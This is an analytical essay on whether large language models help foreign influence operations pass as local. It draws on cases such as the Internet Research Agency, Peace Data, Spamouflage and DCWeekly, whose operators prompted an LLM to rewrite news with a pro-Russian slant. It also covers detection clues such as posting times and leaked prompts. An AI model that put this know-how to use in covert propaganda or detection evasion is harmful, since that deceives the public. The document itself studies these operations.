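# Does Generative AI Remove the Cultural Competence Bottleneck for Foreign Influence Operations?

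## What cultural competence means for an influence operation

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties and hired firms run them, mostly through social media accounts for invented people, websites that imitate news outlets, and articles placed in real publications under false bylines. Between 2016 and early 2023, Meta and Twitter removed well over a hundred of them, from dozens of countries. Some operations are native-run, meaning that their staff belong to the society they address. Others are foreign-run, and their staff have traditionally written in a second language about a country that many of them have never visited. Readers notice their bad grammar, literal translations and mistakes about local life.

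Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can write, translate and converse. They reached a mass audience in late 2022 with ChatGPT, and researchers soon predicted that foreign operators would use them to write like locals. It is hard to tell whether LLMs have removed foreign operators' cultural handicap, partly because "writing like a local" covers several different skills, and partly because an operation needs more than good writing.

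Definitions of an influence operation vary slightly. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) counts any effort to influence public debate or political decisions that relies at least partly on covert activity. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford, describes covert or deceptive efforts to influence a target audience's opinions. Neither definition requires a false message, so a true story published under a false name qualifies, though a lie that an embassy tells openly does not.

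### Why a foreigner needs to pass as local

Many operations aim to change what readers think other people think. A few hundred comments under a news story can make a whole town seem angry. In *The Rise of Generative AI*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues (2023) call this astroturfing and consider it the tactic that generative AI will improve most. It works only if readers take the commenters for fellow citizens, because openly foreign commenters can argue for a view but cannot make it look more common among the public.

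Passing as local also helps an operation survive, since platforms and outside researchers look for signs of foreign authorship and take down the operations they find. Goldstein and colleagues expect messages that don't blend in with their surroundings to be less persuasive, other things being equal.

Some operations need less cultural competence than others. An operator who only wants to bury an awkward story under noise can get by with poor text, and one who leaks genuine stolen emails has to write very little.

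### Four layers

Cultural competence is knowing a society's language, references, institutions, quarrels and manners well enough to pass as a member. An operator can have some of this knowledge and lack the rest. Suppose a foreign operator wants to stir up anger in a Facebook group for Barnsley, a town in the north of England, over the closure of a hospital's emergency department. It invents a persona, a retired nurse called Julie, to post as.

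The most basic layer of cultural competence is correct grammar and translation. When Julie writes, "They closed emergency department without to ask the people," everyone can see that something is wrong.

The next part of cultural competence is idiom, dialect and register (the level and style of language that suits a setting). Julie now writes, "Residents wish to express their indignation at the cessation of emergency services." The grammar is perfect, but nobody in a town Facebook group writes like that. Someone from Barnsley might write, "They've shut A&E and nobody asked us owt."

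Cultural competence also includes knowledge of local institutions, grievances and jokes. Julie has mastered the dialect, but she demands that the council reopen the hospital department, although the National Health Service runs hospitals in England. When a neighbour jokes that at least the car park will be lovely and quiet, she misses the sarcasm and replies that parking is important.

The last layer is a believable local identity. Julie's politics and sense of humour are now faultless, but her account is nine days old, she posts mainly at four in the morning, and none of the former nurses in the group remembers her.

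Real operations have failed at every one of these. Goldstein and colleagues list clues such as a repeated grammatical error, a misused idiom, slang that a genuine community member would not use, and a backtick where a native typist would put an apostrophe. Thin identities led to the exposure of the Inside Syria Media Center, a news site that Russian military intelligence ran with invented journalists. The personas plagiarised one another, and when an editor who had received one of their articles asked about it, the reply was odd enough that the editor started investigating.

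An operation can be strong in one layer of cultural competence and weak in another. In late 2024 Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, found more than 500 Telegram accounts posting pro-Russian comments that an LLM had probably written. Graphika's *The "OrdinAIry People" Who Couldn't Steal Christmas* (2025) reports that when a channel about Latin American migration shared a clip of a Peruvian police officer, dressed as the Grinch, raiding a drug den, the accounts posted 28 indignant replies about the priorities of the US government within minutes. The accounts had localised names and dialects, but they missed the joke. In other channels the network targeted, users complained about bots and administrators banned accounts. Graphika attributes the failure to instructions that fixed the topics and ignored the context, so it remains unclear whether the model could have got the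 joke if its operators had set it up to read the post first.

### Distribution is a separate need

Even if Julie gets everything right, she has no readers without distribution, the means by which content reaches real people: accounts with followers, advertisements, news outlets, radio. Goldstein and colleagues treat distribution separately from writing. They say an operator who wants to use an LLM needs a model that somebody has built, access to it, a way to disseminate the output, and an audience that the output affects in some way. Marcellino and colleagues similarly divide social media manipulation into generating content and delivering it.

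Alexandre Alaphilippe, director of the non-governmental organisation EU DisinfoLab, had already argued for the distinction in Brookings' *Adding a 'D' to the ABC disinformation framework*. Investigators commonly describe an operation by its actors, behaviour and content. Alaphilippe wanted to add distribution, because a platform's recommendation algorithms and advertising tools shape how far a message spreads. In one of his examples, which involved no language barrier, Facebook's algorithm recommended pages with disinformation from a French white supremacist group, helping the group gain nearly half a million followers.

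The two needs are related. Content often spreads because locals choose to repeat it, and they are presumably more willing to repeat something that sounds like them. Marcellino and colleagues expect more authentic personas to reach more people for this reason, and they call high-quality content necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" may be too strong, because an operation can buy advertisements for bad prose as easily as for good, and a celebrity can spread a clumsy claim widely.

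### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale for investigators who have to compare operations that are still running, when nobody can yet measure a change in opinion. It tracks how content passes from one community to the next, which investigators can observe. In a later version for the Carnegie Endowment (2022), Nimmo reduced it to the number of communities that see the content and the number of platforms that carry it. A community here is a group of like-minded people who share a source, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. Platforms include newspapers, broadcasters and celebrities' pronouncements as well as social media. Operators plant their content at an "insertion point", and a "breakout" happens when it spreads organically from there into a new community.

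1. The content stays in one community on one platform. Iran's attempt to influence the 2014 Scottish independence referendum through Facebook ended here, with little response even from supporters of independence.
2. The content breaks out on a single platform, or it sits on several platforms and breaks out on none. Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, posted on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and in its early phase only its own accounts reacted.
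3. The content breaks out on several platforms but has not reached the mainstream press. The QAnon conspiracy theory was at this stage before journalists picked it up. Few operations stay here long, because a story that spreads this widely tends to attract reporters.
4. Mainstream media carry the content. An Iranian operation called Endless Mayfly built a fake website with a false story about Qatar's preparations for the World Cup, and Reuters briefly reported it.
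5. A celebrity or politician amplifies the message. The musician Roger Waters did so by calling the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, fake, a claim that the Russian and Syrian governments were spreading.
6. The operation triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it calls for violence. Russian military intelligence got this far in 2016, when emails that it had stolen from the Democratic National Committee led the committee's chairwoman to resign.

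A category describes an operation at one moment, so the same operation can move up and later back down. It also describes the operation's potential effect, which may not be realized. A politician may repeat a planted claim in a debate and lose the argument. Nimmo rated the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, a six for summoning rival crowds to a street in Houston and inviting one side to bring guns, although fewer than a dozen people from that side came.

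The scale has two further weaknesses as a measure of cultural competence. Most operations in category six leaked genuine documents, as Nimmo points out, so the top of the scale rewards stealing documents at least as much as fluency. The scale can also miss the operations in which fluency matters most. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues more generally that the scale suits operations that seek virality but poorly suits those that try to build relationships or join a community. Goldstein and colleagues mention Iranian agents who got into small Israeli WhatsApp groups and Telegram channels. Doing that takes considerable competence, but an operation that did it flawlessly might never rise above category two.

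### What researchers predicted in 2023

In January 2023 Goldstein and colleagues predicted that LLMs might produce more credible and persuasive messages than "propagandists who lack linguistic or cultural knowledge of their target". They also expected more actors to run influence operations, since culturally appropriate text would become cheap to produce and show fewer signs of inauthenticity. The first prediction is modest because it compares LLMs with foreigners who lack cultural competence and leaves open whether LLMs can match natives.

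They backed the economic side with a small calculation. Say a person can write $L_h$ posts an hour or review $L_r$ machine-written ones, and a share $p$ of the machine's posts are usable. The reviewer then has to read $1/p$ posts, on average, to find a good one. If running the model costs next to nothing, the machine-assisted campaign is cheaper whenever

$$L_r / L_h > 1/p.$$

If 20 per cent of an LLM's posts are usable, using it saves time only when a reviewer can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. This assumes the reviewer can recognise a usable post on sight. A foreign reviewer may not, because someone who could not write Julie's comments may also be unable to tell the good ones from the bad. In that case the LLM relieves the shortage of native writers, but the operation still lacks native readers to review the output, at least until it is good enough to post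 unread.

Rolf Fredheim and James Pamment apply the same idea to hiring in *Assessing the risks and opportunities posed by AI-enhanced influence operations* (2024), which describes the state of things in late 2023. They note that the Russian effort around the 2016 US election needed educated staff who could write native-level English. With LLMs, they argue, a troll farm can choose workers for loyalty without worrying about their language skills or creativity. They expected people and machines to work together, with full automation still some way in the future, and thought LLM text often still sounded slightly off.

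Marcellino and colleagues went furthest in emphasizing local identity. They ask the reader to imagine an online acquaintance who shares a hobby, uses Pittsburgh or Southern speech, gets American jokes, posts pictures of the dog and occasionally mentions a political opinion. Thousands of such acquaintances could be personas controlled by one government. They think the big change is in the plausibility of the messenger more than in the message. As evidence of a bottleneck, they cite Chinese military researchers, who regularly complain of too few staff with foreign languages and cross-cultural understanding. The RAND group argues that software could already handle direct translation, but Chinese operators lacked a feel for American society because their country's internet censorship had cut them off from it. It suggests that LLMs might "bridge this cultural gap".

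According to the same paper, Chinese propaganda abroad often sticks to storylines that are acceptable at home, even when the operation is covert. No model can fix this, because the problem is what the operators are allowed to say.

The 2023 forecasts also differ on which languages to worry about. Goldstein and colleagues expected LLMs to work best against speakers of languages that are plentiful in the training data. Fredheim and Pamment worried most about small languages, whose obscurity had given speakers some protection because few foreign operators had ever been able to work in them. Both can be right, because text in a low-resource language, one with little digital text to train on, may be worse and still be a larger improvement on what foreigners managed before. By 2024 some accounts had dropped the qualifier "may". Aspen Digital's *Language-Based Influence Operations* (2024), a checklist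 for election officials and others, states that AI tools translate "often using appropriate idioms, slang, and grammar".

### What removing the bottleneck would require

To be culturally competent, an influence operation must produce text that members of the target society would believe one of their own wrote, when they read it where they normally see such material. Its posts should therefore be judged against native writing. An operator whose posts have improved from laughable to stiff has made progress but does not yet meet that standard.

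The text would also have to persuade as well as native writing does. Julie's comments could sound exactly right without persuading anyone in Barnsley. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets a strict standard for such effects: a change in behaviour, measured against what would probably have happened without the operation. It treats views, shares and storylines only as intermediate variables. Researchers can make this comparison in experiments, where they control who reads what, but almost never in real operations. Experiments usually measure opinions rather than behaviour, though, and volunteers reading a text in a survey may respond differently from neighbours reading Julie's comments.

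Finally, the better text would have to cause operations to reach further, which is hard to show. An operator who adopts an LLM and buys advertisements in the same month may climb the Breakout Scale for either reason. If distribution was the tighter constraint, better text will change very little. Comparing foreign-run operations with native-run ones that use the same tools helps, since the native operators already had the cultural competence.

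Early evidence on this last point comes from *Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika report (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) that reviewed a set of well-documented AI-enabled operations and judged the expectations of 2023 largely overstated. The operations produced more content faster, but poor grammar was still common and they drew little engagement from real users. However, the sample includes only operations that investigators had caught, and any that went undetected would be missing from every other sample too. Investigators are unlikely to have missed many huge successes, because widely shared stories reliably attract reporters, but a reporter can cover a story without learning who planted it.

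## Before language models: Soviet forgeries, the Internet Research Agency and Spamouflage

The forecasts of 2023 assumed that clumsy language had been holding foreign operations back. Older operations help test that assumption because their writing varied a good deal in quality. Some operators translated word for word, some paid native speakers, and some ran accounts that American journalists mistook for fellow citizens. If language was the main obstacle, the well-written operations should have done much better than the others.

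### The Ku Klux Klan letters

Shortly before the 1984 Los Angeles Olympics, Olympic committees in Africa and Asia received letters in the name of the Ku Klux Klan, the American white supremacist organisation. The letters threatened to shoot or lynch their athletes if they came. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Games and claimed that Los Angeles could not keep athletes safe.

The CIA memo *Alleged KKK Death Threats to Third World Olympic Athletes* (17 July 1984) gives nine reasons for believing that the Soviets were behind the threatening letters. Only two concern language. The letters contained grammatical and syntactic errors that a native speaker would not make, and they hyphenated "Ku-Klux Klan", which is not done in English. The memo adds that real Klan groups usually print their organisation's full name, not just "Ku Klux Klan". A perfect translator who was unfamiliar with Klan leaflets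 could still have got that wrong.

The other seven reasons had nothing to do with the writing, so flawless English would not have removed them. The sender had the committees' correct addresses, including some post office box numbers, which the Klan would probably have struggled to find. The letters surfaced the week the US Secretary of State was visiting Malaysia, one of the threatened countries, accompanied by an international press corps. Soviet media picked up the story very quickly. The FBI said that the Klan had never targeted Asians, and none of the pro-Soviet African and Asian countries that had joined the boycott received a letter.

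US officials still pointed to the letters' language in public. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984), the State Department said in July that the letters bore "all the hallmarks of a disinformation campaign" but did not directly accuse Moscow. In August, Barbash (1984) reported in *U.S. Ties 'Klan' Olympic Hate Mail to KGB* that Attorney General William French Smith had blamed the KGB, the Soviet intelligence agency, based on an analysis that included "linguistic and forensic techniques". Smith declined to give details for fear of helping the forgers improve. The FBI director said the government had hard evidence and was not relying on inference, so the grammar may have been only a small part of the case.

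By Smith's account the letters went to 20 countries and none of them gave in. The grammar probably had little to do with this. The readers were sports officials in Africa and Asia, many of whom presumably read English as a second language. Sports Illustrated's *The Cold War, the Klan and the Olympics* (2020) describes how Anita DeFrantz, whom the Los Angeles organisers had put in charge of getting the African committees to come, telephoned sports ministers worried about their athletes and promised that the Games would be secure. The letters also aroused suspicion because threatening foreign athletes did not fit the Klan's aims, a mistake about American political conflicts that a fluent English writer could also have made.

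A year earlier, US officials had already noticed that forgeries with bad English could work. The US State Department's *Soviet Active Measures* (1983) listed slips in a series of forged American documents. A supposed US military memo used the British spelling "manoeuvre". A business letter referred to "competent bodies", a literal translation of a Russian euphemism for the security services. A forged letter from the American general Alexander Haig to Joseph Luns, the head of NATO, opened with "Dear Joseph", although Haig always wrote "Dear Joe". But the officials conceded that the intended readers might not notice such flaws, especially if they did not speak English, and that a forgery's success often depended as much on readers' existing beliefs as on the forger's skill.

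Their best example was a doctored American planning document that appeared to show US nuclear targets in Western Europe. A Norwegian magazine published it in 1967, and the US government denounced it, but it resurfaced more than 20 times in various countries. In 1982, Finland's largest daily newspaper printed a letter from three doctors, with no known communist connections, who thought it was genuine. By then readers could have learned from many places that the document was fake, so more careful English would hardly have mattered to those who still believed it.

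### The Internet Research Agency's Americans

A troll farm has to keep up its pretence in front of native speakers every day, while a forger needs to fool a reader only once. The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg funded by the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. From 2014 its staff posed as Americans on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and other platforms. Linvill and Warren (2018) called the work "industrial" because the accounts were interchangeable and each class of account had a specialised function.

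The Agency tried early on to make up for its staff's ignorance of the United States. It advertised for freelance writers and specialists to work in Russian and English. In mid-2014 it also sent employees to the United States on what Robert Mueller, the special counsel who later investigated Russian interference, described in his report as an intelligence-gathering mission (quoted in Hendrix, 2023, *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets*).

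The Agency's English was good enough for native speakers in politics and journalism to repeat it, whether or not it struck them as odd. One of its Twitter accounts posed as the Tennessee Republican Party and gained more than 150,000 followers. Several members of the Trump campaign, including Donald Trump Jr. and Kellyanne Conway, cited or retweeted it. Mueller also found that American news outlets had quoted the Agency's tweets as the reactions of real Americans.

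A computer could still find traces of the staff's foreignness. *Characterizing the Internet Research Agency's Social Media Operations* (Boyd, Spangher and colleagues, 2018) compared 969 of the Agency's English-language Twitter accounts with 1,078 ordinary English-speaking accounts from the same period. The researchers removed retweets, links and hashtags and reduced the remaining text to short sequences of parts of speech, such as a pronoun followed by an adverb. They then used a program to try to tell the two groups apart.

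The program's initial success was no surprise, because people who tweet in the style of headlines differ from people who chat. Boyd and colleagues therefore used a technique called unmasking, in which they removed the differences step by step and made the program try again each time. Two samples from the same population should soon become indistinguishable, and when the researchers split the ordinary accounts into random groups, the program did no better than chance at telling them apart. But it could still pick out the Agency's accounts after the last step. Boyd and colleagues concluded that the tweets came from a place where English is not the native language.

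The specific differences make this conclusion less certain. Russian has no articles, so leaving out "the" or "a" is a typical mistake for Russian speakers writing English, yet the Agency's accounts used articles about as often as the ordinary accounts did. The study did not test whether they chose the right article. The biggest differences were in register. Emoji and interjections such as "wow" made up about 4 per cent of the ordinary accounts' text and less than 1 per cent of the Agency's. The Agency's accounts also used "I" about half as often and "we" about twice as often, and they used more long words. Boyd and colleagues caution that these follow-up results are tentative.

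One would expect all of this from someone writing stiffly in a second language, but also from someone who tweets about politics for a living. The comparison group was a random sample of English speakers, most of whom were probably not doing that. A comparison with Americans who argue about politics online all day would have been a better test of whether the Agency's staff sounded foreign.

The writing in the Agency's Facebook advertisements, some of which Boyd and colleagues reproduce, was uneven. One about murdered marines criticizes President Obama with the line "for him the soldiers as well as veterans do not deserve any attention", where an American would probably have left out "the". Another, in the voice of a Black moviegoer, is convincing enough in calling Black actresses "dope and on-point af".

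The Agency also left clues other than its language. It launched most of its advertisements between nine in the morning and six in the evening, Moscow time, and paid for a substantial share of them in roubles. *Still Out There* (2019) trained a model on both behaviour and language to find the Agency's accounts among 170,000 others, and 78.5 per cent of the accounts it flagged belonged to the Agency. Better English would have weakened only the evidence from language.

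### Paying other people to write

After the 2016 election the platforms began to look for the Agency's accounts, and the Agency changed its methods. *IRA Again*, a Graphika report (Nimmo, François et al., 2020), describes three operations in which the Agency mostly avoided writing its own material. In the first, which Facebook removed in October 2019, it largely copied posts from real users. In the second, which became public in March 2020, it employed activists in Ghana to write posts. In the third, which Facebook removed in September 2020, it hired freelance journalists who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

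The methods provided different amounts of cultural competence. A copied post is fully native, but it limits the operator to what somebody else wanted to say. The Ghanaian activists could write what the Agency wanted, and English is the official language of Ghana, so grammar was unlikely to be a problem. But they, too, were outsiders to American society. The Agency had solved the first of the four layers but was still some way from solving the third.

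The freelancers came closest to being authentic. They wrote for Peace Data, a website in English and Arabic that posed as an independent news organisation. Stubbs reported for Reuters that its invented editors advertised for writers on freelance journalism sites and on Twitter. Between February and August 2020, Peace Data published more than 500 articles in English and more than 200 in Arabic, some original and others copied. It wrote for left-wing readers in the United States and Britain, and attacked Joe Biden and the Labour leader Keir Starmer from the left. Nimmo and colleagues found no sign that the freelancers were insincere.

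Hardly anyone read Peace Data, at least on social media. Most of its English posts on Facebook got fewer than ten reactions, and its English page had 198 likes. The Arabic page had about 14,000, but most of these look bought, because one post received eight likes on 19 May and a nearly identical post received more than 9,600 the next day. Four years earlier, in 2016, one of the Agency's accounts, "Black Matters U.S.", had about twenty times the following of the whole Peace Data network on Facebook. The Agency's own Russian staff had built that account, and its writing was less authentic than Peace Data's.

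Peace Data is an imperfect test of what good writing can do. Its English Facebook page was about three months old when Facebook took it down, and Nimmo and colleagues describe the network as still in its infancy. The writers were mostly novices. The people who ran the site also had to do some of the work themselves, and they misspelled a word in the headline of one copied article, "Calls to reduse GHG emissions are not anti-free market". The English editor-in-chief, an invented American called Jake Sullivan, had two Facebook friends, one of whom was another invented editor.

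Still, poor language does not seem to have ended it. Facebook began investigating after the FBI passed on information about the network's activity elsewhere. Nathaniel Gleicher, who led Facebook's work on such operations, said in The Moscow Times' *Facebook Nabs Russia-Linked Campaign to Fuel US Chaos* (2020) that Russian operators had become better at hiding who they were, but that "their impact is smaller and smaller" and Facebook was catching them earlier. Facebook had an interest in saying so, but the follower counts also suggest a small impact.

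Nimmo and colleagues point out that hiring writers creates witnesses. Every freelancer who corresponded with "Jake Sullivan" could later tell a reporter or the FBI about it. The number of articles also depends on how many people the operator can find, pay and deceive. An LLM avoids both problems, which may be its main advantage over what the Agency could already buy in 2020. But it does not replace everything a human recruit provides, and some operators with LLMs still hire unwitting locals.

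### Spamouflage and Unheard Voice

The Agency is the best-known case but not a typical one. Operators elsewhere put much less effort into sounding local, and most of them reached almost nobody. Graphika named the pro-Chinese network Spamouflage because its accounts camouflaged political posts among spam. In the network's early phase, those accounts mostly interacted with each other. When the network began making English videos about American politics in 2020, Graphika found language errors and awkward automated voice-overs in them. Spamouflage's operators later used ChatGPT to help with the writing.

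Poor language may explain why Spamouflage failed, but other explanations also fit. Its accounts were thin and disposable, had few real followers, and repeated the Chinese government's positions to people who had not asked for them. By early 2021, before the network had solved its language problem, some of its posts had begun to reach real users, partly because Chinese diplomats shared them.

Western operators had the same difficulties. In July and August 2022 Twitter and Meta removed accounts that had been covertly promoting pro-Western views in Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arabic-speaking Middle East. Meta said the activity originated in the United States, and Twitter named the United States and Britain as the presumptive countries of origin. Neither company blamed a particular organisation. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, found that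 the average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and that only 19 per cent of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers.

The language was often poor. Intergazeta, a fake news outlet for Central Asia, pieced together Russian articles from word-for-word translations of English ones, and they did not sound native. Other fake outlets posted Russian translations of American embassy press releases. Almost everything for Central Asia was in Russian, with only a few tweets in languages such as Kazakh and Kyrgyz.

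Better language would presumably have helped a little. A reader who finds stilted Russian on Intergazeta has a reason to leave, and an operator who can write cheaply in Kazakh can reach people who would rather not read Russian. But much of the material was dull and of little use to its intended readers, and it seems unlikely that more elegant Russian would have led many people in Tajikistan to share an American embassy's press release.

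The exceptions are instructive. Two of the fake outlets for Central Asia posted videos that attracted hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook. One was about Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols and showed a man who had to remove a sign supporting the Russian army from his car. The other was a television clip about an Uzbek farmer who grew apricots and watermelons in the desert, and it had nothing to do with politics. The same operators, with the same command of Russian, could reach a large audience when they had something that people wanted to watch. (The farmer presumably did little for American foreign policy.)

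The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a connection to the US military. Being recognisably foreign did not stop them from gaining more followers than any account that pretended to be local, though the covert accounts may have wanted the kind of influence that comes from being taken for a local, which an official account cannot have.

The operators had also neglected the rest of the disguise. Accounts in three of the four regional groups almost always posted in the first second of a minute. Several Facebook pages gained thousands of followers within weeks and then lost many of them, possibly because Facebook was deleting fake accounts that the operators had paid for. Some accounts used computer-generated faces. These flaws would remain even if an LLM improved the prose.

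### Whether the Agency's tweets changed anyone's mind

The evidence so far has been about reach. The Agency's Twitter accounts did reach a large number of Americans in 2016, which makes it possible to ask whether a foreign-run operation persuades people once it gets past the language barrier and into their feeds.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, had unusually good data for answering this question. The polling firm YouGov had surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the November election, then asked them how they voted. The respondents had also shared their Twitter names, so the researchers could collect about 1.2 billion posts made during the campaign by the accounts the respondents followed, and look for tweets from accounts that Twitter had since identified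 as the Agency's.

They found that potential exposure to the tweets was concentrated among very few people. One per cent of respondents accounted for 70 per cent of all potential exposures to Russian accounts, and ten per cent accounted for 98 per cent. Strong Republicans could have seen about nine times as many of these tweets as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the median respondent's feed contained no Russian tweets. The average feed contained about four a day, compared with 106 tweets from national news media and 35 from politicians.

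Most people who saw the tweets did not follow the Agency's accounts. They saw the tweets because ordinary users they followed had retweeted them, and by election day these retweets accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of exposures. This reflects well on the Agency's writers, since real people thought the tweets worth passing on. *Engaging with others* found that contact with outside accounts was central to how the Agency's network operated and introduced new accounts.

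Eady and colleagues then compared each respondent's views before and after the campaign. People who could have seen more of the Agency's tweets did not shift more towards Trump's positions on eight issues such as the border wall, come to see the candidates as further apart, or become more likely to switch their vote. The researchers estimated that exposure changed the vote for Trump by −0.18 percentage points, a tiny shift away from the Agency's preferred candidate. The 90 per cent interval ran from −1.15 to 0.78, so the data were consistent with a small effect in either direction.

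Some commentators took the study as proof that Russian interference had been harmless or even imaginary. One of the paper's reviewers had worried about this kind of reading. Tucker, a co-author of the study, spent much of the interview with Hendrix arguing against it, and there are several reasons to agree with him.

The study covers only Twitter. It has no data on Facebook, where the Agency was also active, and it cannot detect the effect of tweets quoted in newspapers or reposted elsewhere. It also does not cover the emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked, which many people consider the more important part of the interference.

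The researchers could not run an experiment, because nobody knew about the accounts in time and assigning voters to read them would have been unethical. People who had Russian tweets in their feeds differed from people who did not. Comparing each person with their own earlier answers removes fixed differences between people, but not differences that change over time. The researchers also knew only which tweets had been available to each respondent, not which ones the respondent had read.

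The concentration that makes the Agency look ineffective also makes its effect hard to measure, because 15 people, one per cent of the sample of 1,496, account for most of the exposure. The researchers could rule out effects on opinions larger than 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect, for all but one of 18 outcomes. But they also cite a large field experiment in which targeted political advertisements shifted opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations. The study therefore shows that the Agency's tweets did not change opinions dramatically, but it can't establish whether they worked about as well as ordinary advertising, on which campaigns spend heavily.

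The upper end of the interval for votes, 0.78 points, is almost the same as Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, the closest state he won in the researchers' comparison. But Clinton would have needed to win several states with larger margins. The estimate also applies to Twitter users, who were only about a fifth of American adults, so the effect across the whole electorate would have been much smaller.

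The study's main limitation on the question of language is that it evaluates only the tweets the Agency actually sent, with no comparison to tweets by native writers. Perhaps better-written tweets would have spread beyond strong Republicans to people whose votes could still change. But the Agency's writing was already good enough for some users to retweet it, and its posts still made up a small part of what most people saw. The researchers point out that even conventional campaigns, with native staff and accurate targeting, usually have minimal effects on how people vote.

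Eady and colleagues also suggest that the Agency may have had its largest effect after Americans found out about it. Years of debate about whether Russia had swung the 2016 election may have made people more willing to believe that the 2020 election had been stolen. Tucker calls this speculation and doubts that the Russians planned it. If it is right, though, the Agency benefited from being caught, and an operation that was never recognised as foreign would not have had this effect.

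## DCWeekly and the experiments on AI-written propaganda in English

DCWeekly, a website in a Russian-backed network, posed as a Washington news outlet. In September 2023 its operators began using an LLM to rewrite other people's articles. Researchers had a nearly complete record of what the site published before and after the change, so they could compare the operation with and without an LLM.

Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Infektion's Evolution*, traced the site to John Mark Dougan, an American former Marine and Florida sheriff's deputy who left for Russia in 2016. Dougan told the BBC that he had sold the site for $3,000 several years earlier and was no longer involved (*How pro-Russian 'yacht' propaganda influenced US debate over Ukraine aid*). Warren thinks he was still connected to its infrastructure. If so, the operation could get help from an American, so it is not a clean example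 of foreigners struggling with an unfamiliar culture.

### From copying to rewriting

DCWeekly needed a constant supply of ordinary news to look like a real outlet, and its planted stories appeared among this filler. At first the operators copied articles, mostly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and the Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site. The English was fine because professionals had written it, but the articles still contained signs of their origin. The operators automatically replaced the source's name with their own site's, so some articles mentioned "Jim Hoft from DC Weekly". Many readers of right-wing sites would know that Hoft founded the Gateway Pundit.

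From 20 September 2023, the articles no longer matched anything else on the web word for word. They were about 200 words long and had the same pictures and facts as Fox News stories from the same day. Linvill and Warren estimate that fewer than one per cent still contained part of the model's instructions, which it had repeated in its output. These instructions show that the operators wanted a cynical tone, criticism of American support for Ukraine, and favourable treatment of Republicans. The operators also had the model score articles for importance, probably to help choose which to publish.

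The new articles contained cultural mistakes that the copied ones did not. On the first day, a weather report about Hurricane Lee became an attack on Fox's forecasters for profiting from fear, and a feel-good piece about a 9/11 ceremony became "Hollow Words and Cynical Remembrance". An American conservative outlet would be very unlikely to sneer at a 9/11 ceremony. The model could presumably have written something respectful, since it was working from a respectful article, but the operators had told it to be cynical. Later, dozens of stories about the Israel-Hamas war included digs at big corporations and drug companies. In one, the model added a note saying that these subjects had nothing to do with the article.

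The profiles of the site's invented journalists were just as poorly made. The biography of "Jessica Devlin", supposedly an acclaimed foreign correspondent, carried a photograph of Judy Batalion, a real author. The picture of "Tina Morris", supposedly a crime reporter, showed a German man who works in IT.

Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 French articles that the same network's later websites published between December 2024 and December 2025. They found leaked instructions or similar leftover text on 50 of the 84 sites. An automated check flagged 238 articles, about nine per cent, and 42 of these contained stray English. One article ended with a ten-point checklist in which the model confirmed that it had condemned Macron and Zelensky and praised Putin. A French reader could notice that without any feel for style. The model's French may have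 been excellent, but an operation that publishes articles without reading them will still sometimes expose itself.

### Before and after the switch

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) treated the switch as a natural experiment. They dated it to 20 September because they could trace every story to an identical original until then, but not afterwards. An article from that day also ended with a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, though models can misstate their own version. The researchers had downloaded the site's articles before anyone exposed it publicly, and they analysed the 22,889 posted between April and November 2023.

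After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues left those months out of the comparison to avoid exaggerating the increase. They suggest that the LLM reduced the work of producing articles, but this can't be the whole explanation, because copying and pasting takes even less work. The LLM probably helped by letting the operators use articles they couldn't publish unchanged. Fox News articles lacked the slant they wanted, and many articles from Russian state media were in Russian.

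Wack and colleagues also measured the range of topics. They used a program that sorts words into 28 topics and estimates what share of each article, $p_i$, belongs to topic $i$. They then calculated each article's entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

An article entirely about one topic scores zero, and the score rises as an article spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it, and it rose regardless of how many topics the researchers chose.

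They read this as greater diversity, but the average measures how much a typical article mixes topics, not how many topics the site covers. A newspaper with one article purely about football and another purely about tax would score zero. The operators' standing instructions put drug companies into stories about Israel, which may have raised the score without making DCWeekly any more like a newspaper.

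A second measure, which is easier to interpret, is how far each article dealt with a given subject. The researchers had another model score this from 0 to 1 and compared June with October 2023. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, and these increases remained after they accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. International news also rose, while American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39, which is odd for a site that claimed to cover Washington. Wack and colleagues say the shift may have been accidental rather than strategic.

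Finally, they tested the articles on 880 American adults. They randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed each reader articles from one period or the other. Readers rated how much they agreed with the article's main point and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially compared with a baseline. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

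This result is weaker evidence about foreign operators' English than it seems, because the older articles came from professional newsrooms, some of them American. It is more impressive that GPT-3 matched these articles than if it had matched text with a language handicap, but DCWeekly's operators had already avoided the language problem by stealing. The LLM let them choose the slant while keeping the quality of the stolen prose.

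### What spread was the planted stories

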